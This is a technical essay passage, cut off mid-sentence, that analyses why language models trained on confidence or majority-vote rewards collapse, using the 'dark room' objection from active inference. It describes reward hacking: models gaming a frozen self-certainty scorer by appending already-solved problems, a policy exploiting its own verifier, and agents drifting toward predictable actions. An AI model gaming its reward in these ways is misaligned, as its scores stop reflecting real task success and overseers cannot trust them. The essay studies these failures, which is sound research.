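When the agent could see a list of allowed actions, learning the wrong observations made it much worse at prediction but hardly affected its success. All three trained agents in these tests also compared more possible actions and repeated themselves less. Without the list, the agent trained with true observations succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 14.5% for mismatched observations and 14.3% for coin flips.

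### Prediction as a separate loss

Wang also tried keeping prediction out of the reward. In these runs, the model learned to predict the text of its next observation, as in pretraining, through an auxiliary loss with a weight of 0.1 alongside the GRPO loss. This loss never enters the advantage, so the division does not affect it, and it does not reward the agent for choosing predictable actions.

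The auxiliary loss improved the 4B model's results in ALFWorld. Wang then replaced the true observations with meaningless targets. The table shows the final evaluations, in percent, for three random seeds.

| Target of the auxiliary loss | Seed 0 | Seed 42 | Seed 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 | 40.7 | 48.6 |
| True next observation | 68.6 | 57.9 | 52.1 |
| Observations in shuffled order | 81.4 | 67.9 | – |
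| Unrelated words in the same format | 87.1 | – | – |
| Unrelated words without the format | 67.9 | – | – |

The meaningless targets did about as well as the true ones or better. Neither making more updates on the same data nor adding random noise to the updates helped. Wang concludes that learning almost any new text regularizes the model, and that a consistent format helps somewhat further. It is unclear why this improves an agent so much. Centering alone, with no auxiliary loss, had reached 57.9%, close to the 59.5% average with true observations.

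The gain was also less reliable in other tests. On a separate set of unfamiliar ALFWorld games, the advantage of true observations over the baseline shrank from 15.4 points to 7.9. In WebShop, one seed scored three points above the baseline and another scored 14 points below it.

With the 8B model, training with the auxiliary loss became unstable. One run with true observations reached 85.0% in the final evaluation, the best result for that model, but the other two fell to zero during training and stayed there. In one of the failed runs, the agent's responses shrank from 179 tokens to 36 per step. A run with half the weight and another with shuffled observations did not collapse. Six runs of this model are too few to establish that true observations are riskier, but the two failures show that an agent can collapse without any prediction reward.

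*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) reports more consistent gains from a similar loss. Its agents type commands into a terminal and learn to predict the output. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, adding this loss to GRPO raised the success rate from 2.7% to 5.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.2% to 10.8% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The models also became much better at predicting terminal output, but without a comparison to models trained on meaningless targets, it is hard to tell whether better prediction caused the higher success rates.

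These results used a weight of 0.05. At 0.1 the agents stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but no longer useful. Since the loss does not reward the choice of command, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the decline to competition between learning to predict and learning to act.

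## Does the dark-room objection predict these failures?

The dark-room objection concerns an agent whose only aim is to avoid surprise and which can influence what it is scored on. Applied to training, it makes three predictions. The agent's behavior should end up with little variety. Its final behavior should not depend on the task, because a dark room minimizes surprise whatever the task is. And its reward should keep rising while its performance falls. The table compares these predictions with the evidence and adds four results that don't follow from the objection alone.

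| Result | Predicted? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Little variety at the end | Yes | True of whatever the reward measures, often false of the rest of the output |
| An end state that does not depend on the task | Yes | True of several large majority-vote runs and of agents rewarded for prediction, false of small training sets |
| Reward rises while performance falls | Yes | True of nearly all long runs on large training sets |
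| Early gains | No | Common, especially in base models |
| Stability with small training sets | No | No collapse with 32 or 128 problems |
| Very short answers | No | Common with some rewards, while others led to padding |
| Rescue by changing only the normalization | No | Prevented the collapse of agents rewarded for prediction |

### Little variety in what the reward measures

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on majority votes among 32 samples. With about 17,000 training problems, the model's accuracy on other competitions peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while a model trained on correct answers kept improving. The collapsed model wrote a very high-entropy string of nearly random tokens and then gave almost the same final answer to every question.

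A model can also keep reasoning correctly after its final answers collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems. The model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for a wheel's top speed and again answered 0. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that a majority-vote collapse in mathematics had little effect on programming and general tests, probably because those tests don't use the boxed final answer where the failure occurs.

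A majority vote rewards only agreement on the final answer, so it doesn't keep the rest of the text sensible or predictable. Similarly, in the smallest of Wang's agents, the entropy of the locations visited fell from 0.91 to 0.09, but the entropy of the agent's output recovered to 0.39 after the collapse. The first prediction therefore holds only if "variety" means variety in what is being scored.

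### One answer for every question

Shafayat and colleagues correctly argue that a model can earn the highest possible majority-vote reward by giving an identical response to every prompt. But any model with one fixed answer per question earns the same reward, including a model that always answers correctly, because its samples agree perfectly. Their argument therefore shows that training could end in a single universal answer, but not that it will.

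The original objection has the same gap. Many situations are perfectly predictable, and critics chose the dark room because it is easy to reach. Shafayat and colleagues similarly expect collapse especially where collapsing is easier to learn than the task. The shared direction in Ding's model is one reason collapsing might be easier. The model also accounts for results on small training sets, where the end state still depends on the task.

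### Reward up, performance down

The evidence supports the third prediction best. In the runs of Shafayat and colleagues, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped just as accuracy collapsed. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that with continued training, self-certainty rose while accuracy on the MATH problems fell to zero, for both Qwen3-1.7B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Self-certainty had seemed the most robust of the confidence rewards, at least in mathematics, but the stable runs that Zhao and colleagues reported were probably too short to show this collapse.

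However, the prediction is not very distinctive. Any reward that only partly tracks what people want could produce the same two curves.

### What the objection leaves out

The dark-room objection doesn't explain why a model improves before it collapses, or why some models take longer to collapse than others. Both depend on what the model already knows. He et al. trained seven models on majority votes and recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards were still accurate. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, this took between 14 and 195 steps. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers.

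Rewarding the sum of log-probabilities leads to very short answers, while rewarding their average leads to padding. Both failures make the output more predictable as measured by the reward, but we can't tell which will happen without knowing the reward formula.

In groups where every attempt failed, normalization made avoiding surprise almost the only thing that training rewarded, even though Wang's agents earned far more reward for completing a task than for predicting well. Because of that larger reward, the dark-room objection should not, on paper, apply to them. The objection describes what an agent rewarded almost only for avoiding surprise will do, but it took an analysis of the algorithm to see that GRPO had produced one.

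### A scorer that changes with the model

In the philosophical debate, the agent's surprise comes from the world and is measured against expectations that evolution has largely fixed. A mammal, for example, cannot easily stop expecting to be warm. The two-room example showed why this matters, because an agent whose expectations could change freely soon preferred the dark room.

A model rewarded for the log-probability of its own answers has no such fixed point. The answers come from the same distribution that scores them, so the KL divergence that Friston's reply relied on is always zero, and the average surprise equals the distribution's entropy. Thornton's case of a model that is accurate by construction, though far-fetched for an animal, describes this kind of training exactly.

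The scorer also changes as the model trains. Suppose a model answers a question with 12 in 50% of samples, 15 in 30% and 9 in 20%. The reward is the log-probability of the answer under either a frozen copy of this starting model or the current model.

| Behavior | Average reward from the frozen copy | Average reward from the current model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Always 12 | −0.69 | 0 |
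| Always 15 | −1.20 | 0 |
| Always 9 | −1.61 | 0 |

The frozen copy still scores 12 above 9, however often the model answers 9. The current model gives the maximum reward to any answer once it is certain of that answer. In a single step, the average update is the same as it would be with a copy frozen at that moment. Over many steps, though, the model can raise its reward for an answer it once gave a low probability by raising that probability.

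Jin and colleagues found signs of this in programming. They had one model trained on self-certainty and another trained on test cases, both after 105 steps, write eight solutions per problem. Training on self-certainty had raised confidence in both right and wrong solutions and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. Confidence was more strongly linked to correctness in the model trained on test cases. So training on the confidence reward was part of the reason it had become less useful for distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones.

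But a frozen scorer is not necessarily safer. When Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a fixed copy of the starting model, the trained model quickly learned to exploit it, whereas a scorer updated along with the model stayed stable in their runs. The table suggests how freezing can fail, since the best behavior under the frozen copy is still to say 12 every time, right or wrong. In longer texts, the model can also learn to produce passages to which the frozen copy happens to assign very high probability. Training can therefore fail without a moving scorer, although a moving scorer explains how training can settle on any answer and why the reward becomes less informative.

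Wang's agents are closer to the original case. Their score depended on what the environment returned, so an agent could not succeed just by becoming confident. Wang also cites a simulated active-inference agent from 2024 that ended up mastering a single repeated action.

### Language models as active-inference agents

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) had already described language models as unusual active-inference agents. In their account, pretraining resembles perception, because the model adjusts its predictions to fit incoming text. Generating text resembles action, because the text has effects. People carry out plans a model wrote, other programs take its output as input, and some of its output ends up on web pages.

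The models of 2023 had no quick way to learn from those effects. Developers trained a new generation about once a year, and few of the previous generation's effects appeared in the training data. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close this feedback loop, for example by training on conversations with users. They predicted that models would then learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody intended it.

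A confidence reward scores a model's output without checking it against anything outside the model. Wang's agents, by contrast, acted on an environment and learned from the results, and they made their observations match their predictions by staying put. Their behavior only weakly supports the 2023 prediction, because Wang rewarded accurate prediction directly. The terminal agents of Shrivastava and colleagues may be a better example. Some of them drifted toward predictable commands without any reward for doing so, although that drift has another possible explanation.

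Some researchers now use the theory to design rewards. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) proposes a reward for training without labels and shows that, under two assumptions, maximizing it amounts to optimizing a version of expected free energy. This version includes a precision weight, defined as 1 minus the normalized entropy of the model's sampled answers, so precision is highest when all the samples agree. Precision in an animal would normally describe confidence in a belief about the world, but here it measures agreement among the model's own outputs. Describing the reward in terms of free energy therefore does not by itself give the model an external source of surprise.

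### Unsurprising input makes for confident output

Surprise at the world and uncertainty in one's own output are different quantities, but in a language model one can affect the other because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, May 2026) studied this effect in models that have gone through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The entropy of such a model's predictions was three to four times lower when it was continuing its own text than when it was reading text from elsewhere. In a comparison of five models, each had lower entropy on its own replies than on those of any other model, so the fact that some models write more predictably than others does not fully explain the difference.

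To test whether surprise plays a part, they took a fixed text and recorded the entropy $H$ of the model's prediction for the next token. They then appended a token with surprisal $S$, chosen from anywhere between the most likely and the quite unlikely, and recorded the new entropy $H'$. The results roughly followed a straight line:

$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+b.$$

If $H$ is 1 nat, a token with a probability of 0.8 has a surprisal of 0.22 and lowers the entropy of the next prediction, while a token with a probability of 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.30 and raises it. The slope $a$ was similar in a base model and its post-trained version. The intercept $b$ was near zero for web text in both models but strongly negative at the start of a chat reply, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Surprise seems to cause these changes in entropy, not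 just correlate with them, because pushing the model's internal activity toward the pattern associated with low surprise lowered output entropy, and pushing it the opposite way raised it.

A model can therefore increase its certainty by writing text to which it assigns high probability. This is like moving to a darker room within a single answer, and it may help explain why a confidence reward so strongly encourages repetition.

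Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that the effect could build on itself. Post-training makes a model more confident, so its own text contains more unsurprising tokens, which lower its entropy further. Their equation gives this idea only limited support. When a model samples from its unmodified distribution, the average surprisal of its tokens equals the entropy, so the first term averages zero however confident the model has become. Entropy should fall through that term only if something makes the tokens less surprising than expected, such as sampling at a low temperature, and the base model did behave this way. The experiment that altered the model's internal activity is better evidence for this idea, because it changed surprise directly.

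None of these models had been trained with a confidence reward. The difference between a model's own text and other text was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters, a size that many of the collapse experiments used. In one model family, the difference had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning.

### Is it just over-optimization?

Much of this has a simpler explanation. A reward that only approximates the real goal can be useful at first and then misleading, as training finds outputs that score well for the wrong reasons. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this by using one learned reward model as a stand-in for a better one. As training moved the policy further from its starting point, its score under the better model rose and then fell. Confidence is an approximate reward for correctness, so we would expect the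 same pattern, including the early gains that the dark-room objection doesn't predict.

Falling variety does not support the objection either, because it also occurs when no part of the reward depends on the model's confidence. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia with GRPO on scores from a separate reward model. The entropy of the first token of Pythia's replies fell steadily, and the replies became more alike in meaning and style.

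Tomihari's explanation involves the last layer of the network. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the feature vector $\phi$, from which the last layer computes a logit for every token. Suppose the model earns a reward $r$ for writing token $y$ after text A. With a learning rate $\eta$, the part of the update that goes through the last layer changes the logits after some other text B by

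$$\eta\,r\,\langle\phi_A,\phi_B\rangle\,(e_y-\pi_A),$$

where $e_y$ is 1 for token $y$ and 0 for every other token, and $\pi_A$ contains the model's probabilities after text A. If the two feature vectors point in broadly similar directions, their inner product is positive, and token $y$ gets the largest boost after text B as well, whatever B is about. The average cosine similarity between feature vectors was 0.61 in Pythia and 0.66 in a Qwen model, where 1 would mean the same direction.

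This applies directly only when the reward is positive. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so training pushes sampled tokens down about as much as up. The measured fall in entropy is therefore stronger evidence than the formula. The experiment's "ground-truth" reward was itself a learned model, so the result does not establish what a reward based on checking answers would do. But Asvin G. and Lindsey cite earlier work in which a standard part of these algorithms, the limit on how far one update can move the policy, lowered entropy even with random rewards.

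The formula may also help explain how a single answer spreads to every question. When training makes the answer 0 more likely on one problem, it also makes 0 more likely on others. If an outside check marks 0 wrong on those other problems, the model unlearns it. Under a majority vote, 0 earns the full reward as soon as it becomes the most common answer. Both kinds of training therefore tend to concentrate the model's answers, but a confidence reward lacks the outside check that corrects this.

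*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) uses "dark room" more broadly, for any state in which an AI agent collects a high internal reward. It gives a laundry robot as an example and compares this to Nick Bostrom's imagined machine that only makes paperclips. Under that definition, the objection covers every failure in the table, but only because "dark room" has become another name for over-optimization.

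In its narrower form, the objection still adds something. Over-optimization implies that training will exploit some flaw in a reward, but not which flaw. If the reward is for predictability, the objection identifies the flaw in advance, which is that the agent can score perfectly by removing variation from whatever is being scored. Better tuning will not remove that option, and in the experiments of He and colleagues it only delayed the collapse. The same division by the standard deviation was involved when Yu's length penalty reduced answers to a few tokens, but a dark room would have been the wrong thing to look for there.

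The objection is also a reason to look at how much control the agent has. Wang's random rewards, which the agent could not influence, did serious damage but never left it permanently stuck.

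## Can a fixed prior stop the collapse of a language model?

In the two-room example, the agent avoided the dark only while its expectations did not shift to match what it observed. In fine-tuning, the frozen reference model corresponds to those expectations, and the KL penalty grows as the trained policy moves away from it. If Friston's reply to the dark-room objection carries over to language models, this penalty should prevent the collapse.

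### Training as inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) made the comparison exact in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They first consider training that only maximizes expected reward. The best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or shares it among outputs that tie. They point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration.

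With a KL penalty, the best policy is the one that came up in the analysis of majority voting:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model. This has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ takes the place of the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. The coefficient $\beta$ determines how much the evidence counts. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty makes for a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to treating the reward as absolute truth.

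Dividing the training objective by $-\beta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ln\pi(y)-\ln\big(\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\big)\big],$$

which is the variational free energy from the street example, with the model's output in place of the hidden state. So training with a KL penalty does minimize a free energy, although surprise at the world plays no part in it.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning works more because of the penalty than because it maximizes reward. They add that active inference avoids collapse naturally because it treats the agent as a generative model. They acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on how to choose settings such as $\beta$.

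*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for sequences of states. Like the original, this version assumes that the reward for each output is fixed. A confidence reward violates this assumption because it changes whenever the policy does. The model's current belief then counts as evidence for itself, which does not happen in an ordinary Bayesian update.

### Confidence as its own evidence

Suppose the reward is the log-probability of the whole output, $r(y)=\ln\pi(y)$. Its average is $-H(\pi)$. The KL divergence from the reference model is the cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}(\pi,\pi_0)$ minus $H(\pi)$, so the objective becomes

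$$-H(\pi)-\beta\big[\mathrm{CE}(\pi,\pi_0)-H(\pi)\big]=-(1-\beta)\,H(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{CE}(\pi,\pi_0).$$

If $\beta$ is below 1, the first term favors low entropy and the second favors outputs that the reference model finds likely. Both are highest when all the probability sits on the reference model's most likely output. At $\beta=1$ the entropy term vanishes, and the same output still wins. Only above 1 does the objective favor variety, and the best policy is then

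$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\beta/(\beta-1)}.$$

Suppose a reference model gives three outputs probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\beta=2$ the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, which is sharper than before but not collapsed.

If a frozen copy of the reference model computes the reward instead, $r(y)=\ln\pi_0(y)$ and the exponent is $(\beta+1)/\beta$. The table gives the best policy's probabilities in both cases, in percent.

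| $\beta$ | Current model as scorer | Frozen copy as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100, 0, 0 | 78.1, 16.9, 5.0 |
| 1 | 100, 0, 0 | 65.8, 23.7, 10.5 |
| 1.1 | 99.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 64.5, 24.3, 11.2 |
| 2 | 65.8, 23.7, 10.5 | 58.2, 27.1, 14.7 |
| 5 | 54.2, 28.6, 17.2 | 53.3, 28.9, 17.8 |

When $\beta$ is above 1, a penalty of $\beta$ with the current model as scorer has the same result as a penalty of $\beta-1$ with the frozen copy. This reduction of 1 is large compared with the coefficients of 0.01 or less used in the experiments with confidence rewards described below. At 0.005, freezing the scorer would hardly help, because the exponent would still be 201.

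Below the threshold, the penalty can still affect which output takes over. Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%. Without a penalty, the second answer takes over if chance in sampling raises its probability above 50%. With $\beta=0.5$, its probability would have to exceed 60%, and with $\beta=0.9$, about 97%. With $\beta=0.005$, it would have to exceed only 50.05%.

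Even collapsing to the reference model's most likely output may be bad, because Korbak and colleagues note that a language model's most likely output is often of poor quality. When the model is meant to write long texts, that output may be a very short one, which would fit the shrinking answers that Zhao and colleagues got with this reward.

If all outputs are equally long, dividing the log-probability by their length $T$ lowers the threshold from 1 to $1/T$. For 1,000 tokens that is 0.001, so a coefficient of 0.005 should be more than enough. But GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the division by length. The threshold is then roughly $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's total log-probabilities in nats. If $\sigma$ is 20, the threshold is about 0.05. The threshold rises as the outputs become more alike, so a penalty that was strong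 enough at first can become too weak. This calculation leaves out padding, which is a further problem when lengths vary.

### A reference that moves with the policy

A majority-vote reward has no such threshold, and the outcome depends on whether the reference is fixed. In the earlier example with $\beta=1$, the majority answer's probability rose from 40% toward 100% because each round used the latest policy as the reference. With a fixed reference, it would have stopped at 64%.

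The limit under a fixed reference is useful only if $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 0.005$, the odds may grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, so the penalty barely restrains the model. Keeping the majority answer below 90% would require a $\beta$ of about 0.38, and more with GRPO, whose normalization usually enlarges the reward differences. The same penalty would also limit useful learning, because a model that starts at 40% accuracy could not get past 90% with a verifiable reward either.

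Some algorithms have a built-in reference that moves with the policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that PPO's standard objective already discourages large steps away from the previous policy. This limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually go.

### A penalty as a stopping point

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* gives a small mathematical example in which rewarding self-certainty first raises accuracy and then lowers it. A model can begin its answer in three ways. The first opening is wrong and has a probability of 80%, the second is correct and has 19%, and the third is wrong and has 1%. The text that follows is least predictable after the first opening and most predictable after the third, so the three openings add 0, 1 and 2 to the reward. Training moves probability from the first opening to the second and then to the third,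 so the chance of a correct answer peaks at 51.5% and then falls toward zero.

The proof assumes no KL penalty. With a KL penalty toward a fixed reference, and without division by the standard deviation, training would converge to the policy $\pi^*$ given above, with these three numbers as the rewards.

| $\beta$ | First opening (wrong) | Second opening (correct) | Third opening (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
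| Before training | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 37.1% | 5.3% |
| 0.46 | 24.7% | 51.5% | 23.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 11.3% | 88.4% |
| 0.005 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The reward sets the path that training follows, and the penalty determines where on that path training stops. With the best penalty, about 0.46, training stops at the peak, but finding that value requires knowing which opening is correct. A trainer who knew that could instead end the run at the peak without a penalty.

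*Conditioning Predictive Models* similarly observes that, in fine-tuning generally, explicit KL penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping at a chosen KL distance. It cites a finding that, at a given distance, training with a penalty achieves more of the approximate reward but no more of the true reward.

### What happened when researchers added a penalty

He and colleagues tested adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005. With majority voting, the penalty brought small early gains, made training more variable and delayed the collapse by about 40 steps. With token entropy and average log-probability, the highest-reward samples were correct slightly more often, but the models still collapsed.

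With the penalty, only the model rewarded for self-certainty did not collapse. But training with this reward also stayed stable when He and colleagues varied the number of samples, so the penalty may not be what prevented the collapse.

They explain the results by saying that such penalties were designed for fixed rewards and cannot stabilize a reward that changes with the policy. The calculations above partly support this, but they also suggest a simpler explanation, that 0.005 is far too weak. A penalty that small would barely restrain the majority answer even if the votes never changed. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about what a penalty a hundred times as strong would do.

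Zhao and colleagues compared four coefficients when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with self-certainty. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| KL coefficient | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| 0 | 59.8 | 8.1 | 39.0 |
| 0.0001 | 61.6 | 9.0 | 36.4 |
| 0.005 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| 0.01 | 61.8 | 13.0 | 39.4 |

The penalty made little difference in mathematics. But on LiveCodeBench the model improved only with the two larger coefficients, so the coding gain that seemed to come from self-certainty also depended on staying close to the starting model. The runs were short, and the differences between neighboring rows may be noise. The coefficient used in the main experiment is also uncertain, because the results match the row for 0.005 but the list of settings gives 0.0005.

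A penalty toward a fixed reference model does not seem to have prevented collapse in the longer self-certainty run in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, where the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B fell to zero between steps 30 and 80. The paper's training objective includes such a penalty, and the compared methods shared their settings, so the collapsed run probably had one too.

### Freezing the scorer

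A more direct way to make expectations harder to revise is to freeze the model that computes the reward. When Zhao and colleagues did this with self-certainty, the exploit mentioned earlier appeared at about step 100. The trained model answered the question, then appended another problem that was already solved. The answers suddenly became much longer, and accuracy collapsed.

The collapse happened because the frozen model scored text on how predictable it was, not on whether it solved the problem. Its scoring never changed, so the cause was not a prior that adapted to degenerate output. Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so any passage that scores above the average raises it. The robot camera that went looking for a tartan flag had a similar defect, because its expectations were fixed but had little to do with the match.

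A KL penalty toward the same frozen model would do little to prevent this trick. Suppose the starting model adds an extra solved problem 1% of the time. A policy that always adds one, and otherwise writes just as before, has a KL divergence of $\ln 100$, or 4.61 nats, from the reference. With a coefficient of 0.005, the penalty is 0.023, while GRPO advantages are typically around 1. The length of the extra passage doesn't matter, because once the passage has begun, the policy continues it just as the reference model would.

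Zhao and colleagues found that training was more stable with an updated scorer. The dark-room debate would suggest the opposite, but two other results make the finding less convincing. Their first attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model also used an updated scorer, and the model still increasingly went on to unrelated problems. The longer training run that ended with zero accuracy also used the current model to compute self-certainty. An updated scorer seems to have postponed the failure in the smaller model, but it is unclear why. Zhao and colleagues suggest updating the scorer periodically, or alternating between frozen and updated scores, when training on a larger scale.

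They also report that confidence separated a model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones better when the model was trained with an updated scorer than when it was trained on correct answers. Jin and colleagues found the reverse in programming, but they had trained their model without a KL penalty, and its accuracy had already declined.

He and colleagues tested freezing the votes instead of a scorer. They sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, determined the majority answers once, and made 1,024 updates with those fixed rewards. Agreement with the majority reached 100%, and accuracy on all three sets of competition problems dropped to zero. A model can therefore collapse even when its reward is fixed. However, the test was harsh because the later updates used samples from an outdated policy, and He and colleagues had found that stale samples speed up collapse on their own.

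### How good is the prior?

If the reference model is the prior, its quality should matter at least as much as the strength of the penalty. He et al. compared different starting models using majority voting and no penalty, so in these runs the prior was only the starting point for training.

One experiment compared Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had been fine-tuned on a larger model's reasoning. More than 80% of the fine-tuned model's rewards were accurate throughout, but almost none of the base model's were accurate by step 200. Fine-tuning may not fully explain the difference, because the fine-tuned model was built from a mathematics version of Qwen that was also fairly stable without this fine-tuning.

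The 8-billion-parameter Llama base model failed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later. When Zhao and colleagues trained a Llama base model with self-certainty, its accuracy likewise stayed near zero, although the instruction-tuned version of the same size improved.

Other comparisons by He and colleagues show that a more capable model is not automatically a safer prior. Instruction tuning helped the Llama model last longest, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct soon gave unanimous answers, as its base model did. Larger models also collapsed earlier than smaller ones of the same type. For example, the 3-billion-parameter version of OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra mathematics training, outlasted the 8-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps.

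He and colleagues propose measuring the quality of a model's prior by how long the model can train on majority-vote rewards before fewer than 1% of them are accurate. They call this the Model Collapse Step. Across the seven models, it predicted the gain from ordinary training better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts and its chance of solving it in one. They estimate that measuring the Model Collapse Step for all seven models took 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training them on correct answers.

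The seven collapse steps were 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. These form two clusters, so much of the correlation may come from a difference between two groups of models. He and colleagues define a reward as accurate if it matches the reward that the correct answer would have given, so finding the collapse step requires the correct answers, although they present the measure as not needing them. The measure could still help trainers choose among models before an expensive run, since those who plan to use verifiable rewards already have the answers.

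### Two rewards and a selective penalty

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, May 2026) applies a KL penalty more selectively. The penalty, called KL-Cov, targets the tokens that account for a disproportionate share of the fall in entropy. The method combines two confidence rewards, one based on voting among clusters of answers and the other on self-certainty, computed over the tokens of the whole output. In mathematics and programming, the paper reports more stable training than with earlier methods that use no correct answers, and results close to those of training with correct answers.

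They normalize the two rewards with *GDPO*, a variant of GRPO for several rewards. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing, so an answer that is accurate but long can get the same score as one that is short but wrong. GDPO normalizes each reward separately. As a likely side effect, when all the samples agree, the vote stops affecting learning but differences in self-certainty still count in full. With voting alone, learning would stop at that point, as it seems to have done with 32 problems. The selective penalty may therefore have more to counteract than it would with voting alone.

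KL-Cov also may not be a fixed prior. Ganqu Cui and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and penalized movement away from the policy that had generated the latest samples. If Joarder and colleagues did the same, the penalty slows the loss of variety but doesn't limit how far the model can drift. The second reward doesn't provide an outside check either, because a wrong answer scores highest on both rewards when every sample gives it with high confidence.

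## Can rewards for information or exploration stop it?

The agent with the lamp left the dark room because it could learn how the switch was set by looking at the lamp. A language model that answers questions and is rewarded for its own confidence has nothing comparable to look at, which limits how much the two remaining resolutions, valuing information and rewarding exploration, can help it.

### What a sampled answer can tell the model

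Let $C$ be the correct answer to a prompt $x$, and let $Y$ be an answer sampled from a model with weights $\theta$. The trainer draws $Y$ from the distribution $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ using random numbers that have nothing to do with $C$. Given the prompt and the weights, the sample therefore carries no further information about the truth:

$$I(C;Y\mid x,\theta)=0.$$

Drawing more samples gives the model no new information about the correct answers. Neither does counting votes or measuring entropy, because the result depends only on the samples and the weights. Each update also depends only on these, so an entire training run on unlabeled prompts adds no information about the correct answers beyond what the prompts and starting weights already contained. In an expected free energy for this model, the information term would be zero for every answer it could give.

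Training on the majority vote can still raise accuracy without teaching the model anything about which answer is right. Suppose a model answers 12 in 60% of samples and 15 in 40%, and that these are also the probabilities that each answer is right. Its samples are correct 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$). If training raises the probability of 12 to 99%, the model is correct almost 60% of the time, because it has nearly stopped giving the less likely answer. But it is now badly overconfident, and the average surprisal of the correct answer under the model rises from 0.67 to 1.85 nats.

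### Learning by computing

One objection is that this definition of information ignores the work of computing. The product of 317 and 429 follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would gain no information by working out that it is 135,993, but anyone else would. Similarly, a language model may be able to work out an answer that it rarely gives on the first attempt. Sampling 64 answers and tallying them is a computation, and training on the result can teach the model to do in one attempt what used to take 64.

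The objection is correct but limited, and the effect it describes probably explains some of the early gains. But voting soon stops helping, because it only finds the model's most common answer and adds nothing once the model always gives that answer. To keep learning, the model needs a computation that makes different mistakes from its first guess.

Checking is a good candidate, because some problems are much harder to solve than to check. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 36, finding (5 + 7) × 3 takes some searching, but checking it takes two operations. Suppose 10% of a model's proposed solutions are right, and when the model checks them, it approves 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. An approved solution then has a 33% chance of being right.

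He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 Countdown problems. Each model proposed a solution and then, when given a second prompt, judged whether it was right. Both became more accurate on new problems than models rewarded for average log-probability. Around step 200 the verdicts became less reliable, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting the verifier. They then recovered and stayed more than 50% accurate, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from just over 60% to over 80% with either of two checking prompts, but the base model succeeded with only one.

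It is unclear whether the model was trained only on its own verdicts. He and colleagues say they computed the reward scores with a ground-truth function that evaluates each expression, but they also describe the model's own verdict as the reward used in training. If the function's scores were used in training, an outside check contributed to the result. If they were used only to measure progress, the experiment supports the objection, at least for a task where checking is simple arithmetic.

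### Variety without answers

An exploration bonus might at least keep a confidence reward from narrowing the model's answers. Ding tried a bonus for variety across problems. Suppose each problem has two possible answers, one of which is +. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability of answering + on problem $i$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p_i$ over a batch. The trainer adds $\beta H(\bar p)$ to the objective. This bonus is largest when the model answers + half the time overall, and it does not discourage confidence on any single problem.

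In Ding's model of coupled problems, the bonus shrinks a small shift shared by all the problems if

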